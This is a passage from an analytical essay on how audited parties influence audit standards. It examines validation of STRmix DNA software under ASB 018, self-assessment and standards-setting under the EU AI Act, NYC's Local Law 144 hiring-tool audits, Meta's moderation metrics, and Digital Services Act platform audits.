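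A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the software misses 2% of contributors when the analyst enters the right number of contributors, and 20% when the number entered is too low. A laboratory that tests with the right number will report a miss rate of 2%. If its analysts enter too low a number for 25 samples in every 40, and the right number for the rest, they will miss about 13% of contributors in practice. The 25 in 40 is a real figure and the two miss rates are hypothetical, but any large difference between them would have a similar effect.

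The problem is partly that the standard defines the system as "software, or software and hardware", which leaves out the person using it. Two other clauses require laboratories to evaluate user inputs and to "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can satisfy both by changing that number and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down, without measuring how many more errors its analysts' mistakes cause.

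Some laboratories may not have done all the testing themselves. In a memo at the front of Colorado's report, the quality director writes that ESR, the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, submitted the validation summary and the data files. ESR's copyright notice appears on that report and on one of New York's. This doesn't prove that ESR ran the tests, but if it did, even the "user" estimates could have come from the developer's staff, whose training may have differed from that of the analysts who would handle real cases. The standard says that "the laboratory shall validate" the software but doesn't specify which parts of the work the laboratory must do itself.

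### What counted as failure

The standard's definition of validation refers to "predetermined specifications", meaning levels of performance that the laboratory fixes before it tests. No clause requires the laboratory to write these down, and the reports mostly don't include them. They say instead that likelihood ratios for true contributors "should be high", or that results were "close" or "intuitive". In some of Maryland's tests, up to 1.3% of the results for non-contributors wrongly pointed towards them (false positives), and up to 16% of the results for true contributors wrongly pointed away from them (false negatives). The laboratory concluded that the software had performed as expected. A defence lawyer and a prosecutor might well disagree about whether those rates are acceptable, but none of the reports discusses what the people who rely on the results would need.

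Without a stated threshold, a laboratory can call almost any result expected. One New York report says that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five reports describes an error as unacceptable or uses the errors to rule out a type of sample, although setting such limits is the main purpose of validation. Some laboratories did decide to call weak results, such as likelihood ratios between 0.001 and 1,000, inconclusive. That's sensible, but it doesn't help when the software produces a very high ratio for the wrong person. Elsewhere the reports rely on the analyst. New York wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice certain errors and rerun the software, but it hadn't tested whether analysts do.

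The amount of testing also varied widely. To test whether STRmix could identify the contributors to a mixture, Maryland used 30 two-person and 17 five-person mixtures, while New York's later validation used 169 and 40. Palm Beach didn't measure the precision of its new version of STRmix (how much the answer changes when the same data are run again), saying that its validation of an earlier version and its other experiments were enough. All of these could pass, because ASB 018 calls for "sufficient" studies without setting a minimum or requiring laboratories to explain their numbers.

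### How much can five reports show?

The finding that all five complied depends heavily on the permissive reading. Jin and colleagues say so, and explain that they wanted to find out what the text allows, not how an accreditor would apply it. There is some evidence that laboratories can read it more strictly. An entry in the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, with a certificate from the Texas Department of Public Safety's laboratory in Austin, shows only partial implementation of ASB 018 from October 2023. The missing provisions included the annex's guidance on documentation, and full implementation took until May 2025. Jin and colleagues, by contrast, treated the documentation requirement in the main text as automatically met by any laboratory that had written a report.

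Three of the five reports predate the standard, a fourth, from 2021, doesn't mention it, and only Maryland's claims compliance. The study therefore can't show that ASB 018 made practice worse, or how laboratories behave when they try to follow it. But the older reports are still rather damaging, because if validations from 2016 to 2019 already satisfied the wording, those laboratories didn't have to change anything to comply, and the standard may have mostly endorsed existing practice. This is fairly similar to how the judges Edelman studied came to accept whatever structures employers had already adopted.

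The sample is also small. Jin and colleagues estimate that around 100 such reports exist, and laboratories chose whether to put theirs in the repository. All five in the sample used the same program, and the researchers attribute many of the reports' similarities to a template from its developer and an older set of guidelines. Two of the five researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, so they know it unusually well but also have a professional stake in the argument.

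The study also doesn't show why the committee chose such loose wording. Laboratories may have pushed for it. Members may also have had a legitimate reason, since a small county laboratory and New York City's handle different cases with different equipment, and one fixed threshold might suit neither. But that reason can't fully explain the wording, because ASB 018 could let each laboratory choose its own threshold and still require it to write the threshold down before testing, which it doesn't.

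The committee process had one clear advantage over the arrangement at Facebook. AAFS publishes its standards free of charge, so outsiders could check ASB 018 clause by clause and identify the loopholes, whereas the public saw only a redacted account of the criteria for Facebook's privacy programme. The board may now close some of those loopholes. OSAC (2025) carried a notice in December 2025 that the board would begin revising the standard, but AAFS still lists the 2020 edition as the published one.

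### When may a provider assess itself under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act, which became law in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also be high-risk because it is used in a listed area, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or border control. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

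For nearly all the listed uses, the provider does this itself, without an outside auditor, under a procedure in Annex VI of the Act. It checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

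Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are a partial exception. Their providers may assess their own systems under Annex VI only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, or the official specifications that replace them. Otherwise an outside body must assess the system. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product, which often includes an outside assessor.

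A provider can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk. Article 6 allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A program that converts applicants' CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that scores the applicants wouldn't, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. The provider must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. The authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

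This provision likewise lets the provider decide that an audit duty doesn't apply, but with more safeguards than such provisions usually have. The ban on exempting profiling removes many of the most worrying cases. However, the provider makes the first judgement alone, and the authorities can challenge a doubtful exemption only if they notice it.

### How a committee's text gets legal force

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, the risk that remains after a provider has taken precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't define how much bias is acceptable. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity" with the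 requirements the standard covers, and an authority that suspects the provider's system of breaking the law has to overcome that presumption.

A gap in a harmonised standard is therefore more serious than a gap in ASB 018, which a judge is free to disregard. It is also harder for anyone else to notice, since the provider usually checks its own compliance. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. He says a standard might prescribe steps for detecting and addressing bias in data, and a company could complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee writing the standards, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on processes, and that this can make it harder to enforce an outcome.

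### Who sits on the committee?

The committee is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021. Individual experts debate the drafts in working groups, and national standards bodies vote on them. Trade unions, consumers, environmental groups and small businesses each have an EU-funded organisation to represent them, but those organisations can't vote.

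CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources. It identified 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. IBM and Microsoft had four current employees each. But more than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies, so the count is better evidence of industry's strength than of control by large American technology companies.

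In written answers to the group in January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants, and defended this on the grounds that technical standards need industry's expertise. It later gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Citing a questionnaire launched in March 2025, it said that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

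Both could be roughly right. The Commission had put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including the 78 people from companies and consultancies, industry's share would be 39% if everyone the group missed came from elsewhere and 68% if they all came from industry. Consultants also complicate the comparison, because a self-employed one might tick "independent" on a questionnaire. The Commission didn't say how many experts had answered. Nobody can settle the matter from official records, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

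Some national bodies do publish their members, so this part of the group's evidence is stronger. National bodies also hold the votes. On the British AI committee, more than half of the 89 members came from industry and two from civil society. On the Dutch one, 30 of 52 came from industry. The French committee also had an industry majority, with 4% from civil society. A multinational can join several of these bodies through its local offices. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they all worked for the same company. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although the rules require a head of delegation to present the national committee's agreed position.

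Who supplies the first draft of a standard may matter more than who attends the meetings. Shrishak says that work on a standard often starts with an open call for contributions, and that companies submit their internal policies. The closer the final text is to a company's policy, the less the company has to change. This is one person's account, but it is a plausible way for an audited party to shape a standard without a majority or any misconduct. An official on one national AI committee told the group that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write.

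Other interests have some influence. According to the Commission, the organisation for small businesses chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But small businesses that sell AI will also have to meet these standards, so giving them the chair mostly shifts power from some audited parties to others. The four organisations together receive about €4.2 million a year from the EU for all their standards work, not only AI. As ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains, anyone in a member country may comment on a draft during a public enquiry, but by then the draft already contains the main choices.

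### The Commission as a check

The committee doesn't have the final say. Seven Commission officials follow its work as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen people from the Commission reviewed all the drafts. Their checklist covers, among other things, whether a standard is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, whether others could reproduce its tests, and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence. The words "consider" and "address" in ASB 018 are probably too vague to meet the first criterion. The reviewers found several problems in the committee's drafts, including with how detailed the technical requirements were.

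The Commission had used EY, the firm that examined Meta's figures, for such reviews of earlier standards. EY also has representatives on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry, and the Commission confirmed that EY wouldn't review the AI standards. The Commission is relying on its own staff instead. If they find a standard inadequate, the Commission can refuse to cite it and consider writing its own specifications. But it can't rewrite the standard's technical content, and a refusal would leave providers waiting even longer.

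The clearest sign that this review matters is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Large technology companies wanted to use it to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, according to an expert who spoke anonymously to Corporate Europe Observatory. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. The Commission ruled it unsuitable because it treats risk differently from the Act. The standard is concerned with risk to the organisation, such as the cost to a bank of a lawsuit over a faulty lending program, while the Act is concerned with risk to people, such as the applicants the program wrongly refuses. Experts on the committee had also objected, so the Commission's review was not the only reason the companies didn't get the standard they wanted. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

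In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the process lacked transparency and balance. The European Commission had already called transparency a key principle of standards organisations, and its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says the principle is part of a code of conduct that all participants must respect. Under the same code, participants must not reveal who else took part, or whom those people work for, unless they have consent or the official minutes include it. The Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but suggested ways for it to encourage more openness. She assessed the Commission's conduct, so the decision doesn't establish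 that the committee is balanced.

### Late standards and postponed rules

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because the most active experts tend to come from organisations that can afford to pay for their time.

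By October 2026 one standard had come out, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The others were still in development. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

In 2026 the EU amended the law to postpone the rules for the listed high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. The only sign that companies delayed the work to gain this time is that some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected it. A committee of a couple of hundred experts who must agree on how to measure fairness would probably be slow anyway. But whatever its cause, the delay benefits the companies that have to comply and leaves the people the rules should protect waiting longer for that protection.

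A company that wants a certificate in the meantime can still get one under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires the company to set the boundaries of its AI management system, so it can include one product or office and leave out others. The company also assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and explains in a "statement of applicability" why it has included or left out each control on the standard's list. This is much like certification under ISO 27001, where the company also helps set the requirements it must meet. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in 2025, adds to the general rules for certification bodies by setting requirements for auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on an audit. The general rules already require a certificate to state its scope without being misleading or ambiguous. These requirements should make certifiers more competent and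 certificates clearer, but the client still draws the boundaries. If a company certifies the management of its customer-service chatbot and leaves out its hiring software, a buyer of the hiring software can learn this only by reading the scope on the certificate.

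## What happens when a law requires an algorithm audit but leaves the company to fill in the terms?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, but two other laws already require outside audits of algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose between applicants, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines. Companies have published audits under both laws, so researchers can check how the companies and their auditors handled the parts of the standard that legislators left open.

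### Two audits that no law required

Some sellers of hiring software commissioned audits before New York required any. HireVue, whose software scores recorded job interviews, hired ORCAA, a consultancy run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA examined one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants such as new graduates. In January 2021 HireVue announced that its assessments had proved to work as advertised on fairness and bias, which sounded like a claim about all of them. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution read ORCAA's report and objected that it didn't support such a broad claim. ORCAA hadn't examined the products that had drawn the most criticism, including the analysis of applicants' faces, which HireVue was by then abandoning.

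The second company, pymetrics, had applicants play short computer games and compared their results with those of an employer's successful staff. It paid Northeastern University a little over $100,000 for a team of computer scientists to inspect its source code. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported the result in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), which several pymetrics employees co-wrote. The team mainly examined whether the code did what pymetrics said it did. The company said it tested each model against the four-fifths rule before a client used it. The team checked whether the software ran that test, whether the models used applicants' race or sex directly, and whether a careless or dishonest employee could get round the safeguards. They concluded that the software worked as pymetrics had described.

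The researchers defended this kind of agreed scope as a way to get audits done at all. Outsiders rarely see a company's source code, and an auditor can confirm or refute a specific claim about it. They recommended that audits be practical and constructive as well as independent, so that more companies would have a reason to volunteer. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) responded to the researchers' paper, which FAccT, an academic conference, had accepted. It treated the paper as a key example of research with a conflict of interest, and objected that such research leaves questions unasked and excludes affected people.

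The critics' objection to the payment seems less persuasive, because an unpaid team would presumably have read the same code and reached the same answer. But they seem to be right that the audit's questions were a problem. Pymetrics had picked the four-fifths rule as its measure of fairness, and the audit didn't examine whether skill at the games had much to do with skill at the job. Similar rejection rates for men and women don't help an applicant who was rejected by a game that is irrelevant to the job.

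### Which tools does New York's law cover?

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules recognise three ways of meeting this test. The employer can rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other factors.

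All three depend on how the employer uses the software. Suppose an employer gives a program's score 40% of the weight and two interviewers' ratings 30% each. The employer needs an audit because the score outweighs each interviewer's rating. If it changes the weights to a third each and never lets the score overrule the interviewers, it no longer needs one, even though the program is the same and an applicant with a poor score will hardly notice the difference.

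The employer makes this judgement itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) traced how the wording came about by reading the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules and interviewing 17 people who worked with the law, most of them in the auditing business. Civil society groups had often asked the city to drop "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. One hiring platform also proposed replacing the independent auditor with an internal team, but the city didn't agree.

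This is decent evidence that the audited industry wanted the narrower wording, though the city may also have had its own reasons for it. Without some limit, an employer might need an audit for every spreadsheet that ranks applicants by exam results. But the city could have chosen a limit that didn't depend on weights only the employer can see.

### What the auditor has to calculate

The law defines the arithmetic much more precisely. If a tool selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone. The auditor makes these calculations by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

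An employer can't replace this calculation with one it likes better, so the law closes off one of the easiest ways for a bad system to pass. But the scoring rate can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 are men, women get interviews at a third of the rate that men do. Holistic AI, an audit firm, raised a related problem in a comment collected on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the rule page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). It warned that scores clustered around two separate values could make the metric misleading.

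Local Law 144 doesn't require the audit to test for discrimination by age, disability or pregnancy, or to check whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law also sets no pass mark. Under this law, an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure and can keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

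The choice of data is open too. An auditor may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and from different kinds of job. So the hypothetical employer whose program passed at 0.85 for two jobs together but failed at 0.60 for one of them could comply by publishing the pooled figure. If there aren't enough real records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that doesn't come from actual use of the tool. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also leave the auditor, or some standards body, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

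One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though that auditor and others said they would never do it. Software vendors, which hold much of the data but have no duties under the law, often resisted handing it over. Some audits used guesses about applicants' race or sex based on their names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because the US population is split about evenly, but an audit based on that assumption can't measure how the tool treats women.

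### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a diligent job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and only 11 had posted both.

The students found audits for about 5% of the employers, but the compliance rate could be much higher. An employer for which they found no audit may not use such software, or may use it and have concluded that the law doesn't apply. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or have posted its audit somewhere the students didn't look. If only 18 of the 391 employers used covered tools, all of them complied, but if 180 did, the rate was one in ten. Nobody outside the companies knows how many used covered tools. Wright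 and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell non-compliance from exemption.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found other employers that had become wary of the tools, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. So some audits are missing because employers stopped using the tools. Employers that went back to human screeners don't have to publish anything about how biased those screeners are.

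The 13 distinct audit reports that employers posted contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tools were fair or whether employers with worse results hadn't posted their audits, but they had some reason to suspect the latter. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Some auditors said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and didn't answer when the researchers asked why.

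An employer can have a rational motive for hiding an audit. The city's fine is at most $1,500 a day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant to sue. The employer's lawyer may well advise that breaking the disclosure law is the cheaper risk. A federal retreat from the four-fifths rule would weaken this motive, but applicants can also sue under state and city law.

The Cornell sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or fast-food chains. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

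### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for longer and found more reports. By November 2024 they had collected 44, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has a stake in how the city regulates these tools, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

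Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits, while the Cornell sample had nine such ratios out of 386. Much of the gap arises because the first figure counts audits and the second counts individual ratios. One audit can contain twenty or more ratios, for each sex, each race and each combination. If each of twenty ratios had the Cornell sample's chance of being below 0.8, and they were independent, about 38% of audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later sample.

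This result counts against the simplest suspicion about self-selected audits, that companies publish only flattering ones. About half the published audits contain a number that the company would probably have preferred not to show, and it is there because the law prescribes the calculation. A low ratio doesn't prove bias, since chance can move the ratio a long way when a group has few members. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group fared worse than a white one by the four-fifths rule. The rest showed no clear pattern.

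Missing information is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. The calculation simply leaves them out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues worked out the highest and lowest possible rates for each group. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were successful, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

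*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known Black applicants and half of the applicants in the group with the highest selection rate, so the published ratio is 0.90. If 50 more applicants didn't state their race, the true ratio could be as low as 0.60 (if all 50 are Black and the tool rejected them) or as high as 1.27 (if all 50 are Black and it selected them).

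The lower bound was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios with enough information to calculate it. That figure is a worst case, because the unknown applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, it fell to 28%. Even so, many of the reassuring ratios could be wrong.

Some audits had little connection with real hiring. About 16% of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor had applicants' scores generated by a random-number function, and in another the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. When audits used real records, readers often couldn't tell how many came from the employer that had posted the audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that appear to share some of the same underlying results. Pooling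 data across employers may be an innocent explanation. But JetBlue applicants presumably want to know how JetBlue uses the tool, including the score it requires, and a shared result may not show that.

Even the prescribed calculation left auditors with choices to make. An impact ratio compares each group with the most successful one, so it can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. If one auditor excludes a small group with a very high selection rate and another includes it, they will get different ratios for every other group.

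Companies and auditors described these results more confidently than the data allowed. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that biases did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. An auditor gave "passes" on various standards to tools for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The law doesn't define a passing result, so these standards must have come from somewhere else. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had recorded a failure.

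### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints. An applicant who doesn't know that software has rejected her is unlikely to complain. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed those two years and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and that 75% of the calls never reached the department.

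The department reviewed the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also had trouble identifying violations when employers posted no audit or didn't disclose that they used AI, according to a summary published by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is null compliance again, but here the regulator can't tell whether an employer is violating the law.

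The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. These would help, because an official who watches a recruiter use the software can see how much the score matters. But better phone routing won't much help applicants who don't know there is anything to report.

The definition of a covered tool appears not to have changed in 2026. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, but doesn't amend Local Law 144. Hoodline reported in May on a proposal for a city office to handle complaints about AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that the department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, was emphasising enforcement of existing laws. If the department becomes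 stricter, it will catch employers that have posted imperfect audits much more easily than those that have decided they are exempt.

### The figures Meta chose for itself

Online platforms also had a voluntary audit before a compulsory one. EY examined Meta's content-moderation figures for the end of 2021, but Meta had chosen the metrics. The "proactive rate" shows why that matters. It is the percentage of the content Meta acted on that Meta found before any user reported it.

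Suppose users post a million messages that break Meta's hate speech rule. Meta removes 50,000, and finds 48,000 of those before anyone complains. Its proactive rate is 96%, but 950,000 hateful messages stay up. Recalculating the rate won't reveal them, because the formula doesn't include messages that Meta missed. The example is realistic. Internal documents released by whistleblower Frances Haugen in 2021 included an estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech, while it was reporting a proactive rate above 90%.

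Meta replied, fairly, that people should look at prevalence instead. This metric estimates the share of viewed content that breaks the rules, based on samples that reviewers label. It includes violations that Meta missed, and EY examined it along with the other metrics. But the reviewers apply Meta's own definition of hate speech, so narrowing that definition would lower prevalence even if Meta removed no posts. Still, Meta published at least one metric that could embarrass it, and the proactive rate mostly misleads people who read it alone.

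### What the Digital Services Act leaves open

Under the DSA, platforms no longer decide whether to have an audit. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates them and publishes the list, and a company that disputes its designation has to go to court. Article 37 requires each designated company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor has to reach "a reasonable level of assurance" about the platform's compliance with all its obligations under the Act. Article 37, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), allows an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must also recommend specific measures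 and a timetable.

Many of the obligations depend on phrases that the Act doesn't define, such as "plain and intelligible language". A supplementary law, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, sets out how the audits should work. Before the audit begins, the platform must describe its internal controls and hand over the benchmarks it uses to assert or monitor its compliance. The auditor can use these benchmarks, but must analyze the risks itself, choose its own methods, decide how large an error has to be to matter, and reach its own conclusion on each obligation. The platform may not unduly influence the work.

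Under the regulation, auditors are therefore expected to question the platform's benchmarks, but they can do so mildly. If an auditor has reservations about a benchmark and still concludes that the platform complied, the result is "positive with comments". A single negative conclusion makes the opinion on the whole platform negative. A platform therefore has a lot to gain from a definition that turns a negative conclusion into a positive one with comments, and an auditor that wants to keep the client can give that result as an easy compromise.

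In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) observe that the regulation gives little guidance on how much evidence is enough. It requires evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and leaves the rest to professional judgement. They accept that a more rigid standard could fit some platforms badly and go out of date as algorithms change.

### How auditors interpreted the same duties

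Solarova and colleagues compared four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. They looked at how the auditors had tested duties that concern algorithms:

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options had worked throughout the period |
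| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Said it had validated the sorting of users into minors and adults | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
| Don't target advertising by sensitive data such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could choose only from permitted categories | Noted that a contract made the party controlling the data responsible for it | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

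The rule on advertising to minors shows most clearly how a definition can affect an audit's result. A platform may not show someone advertising based on profiling if it is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. In the Meta audits, reasonable certainty meant the user's stated age. Suppose a thousand 15-year-olds use Instagram and 300 of them gave a false adult date of birth. Meta shows no such advertising to the 700 who told the truth and treats the other 300 as adults. An auditor who goes by stated age will find that Meta complied in every case.

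For YouTube, EY wrote that the company used "various data sources and inputs" to sort minors from adults, and that EY had validated this "with reasonable accuracy". That is a more demanding interpretation than the Meta audit's, since it might catch a child who lied about their age. But the public report gives no error rate and doesn't explain how EY did the validation, so a reader can't tell how many children the system missed. The Meta audit was clearer about what it had tested.

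Meta's interpretation has some basis in the DSA, which doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. Many people would also dislike a platform that studied their behaviour to guess their age. But Meta already holds a great deal of data on its users, and the stated-age test gives it no reason to use any of it.

The same firm, EY, audited both companies. If auditors alone settled the meaning of phrases like "reasonable certainty", EY would probably have applied one interpretation to every client. It had enough experience to develop one, since *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists published audits of nine services, including Apple's App Store, Pinterest and Snapchat, and EY carried out many of them. The most natural explanation is that EY started from each client's own approach. The audits may also have differed because separate EY teams did them,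 or because the two companies' systems are different, and the public reports don't show which explanation is right.

Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted that it couldn't verify something, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. KPMG said it couldn't establish that users' choices about recommendations had worked for the entire period, because it didn't have evidence on every change TikTok had made to its systems. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings, which shows that the settings worked when EY tested them. KPMG's standard seems closer to what the law requires. If platforms learn that a candid auditor produces worse results, they may prefer a less candid one next time.

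This evidence comes from three companies in one year. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the missing error rates may be in the confidential parts. They also have their own alternative to promote, in which auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. For the minors rule, an auditor could set up accounts that claim to be 19 but behave like 14-year-olds, and see what advertising they get. This would test the system's behaviour without relying on the platform's description of it, but someone would still have to decide whether such an account should count as a known minor.

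The auditors' opinions don't bind the Commission. A platform without a positive opinion has a month to explain in writing how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission can also investigate whatever the opinion was, and in TikTok's case its investigation came first. KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, one of the subjects outsiders had the most doubts about, because the Commission was already examining it.

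The Commission later partly addressed the stated-age definition in its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which don't accept users' own declarations as an adequate way to establish their age. The guidelines aren't binding, and they interpret the general duty to protect minors rather than the advertising rule, so a platform could argue that its definition for advertising still stands. But an auditor who accepts stated age now has to justify that choice more fully. The 2026 annual audits are the first to cover about a full year under the guidelines, so they are a good place to look for a change in EY's criteria.

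### Fixed arithmetic or fixed coverage

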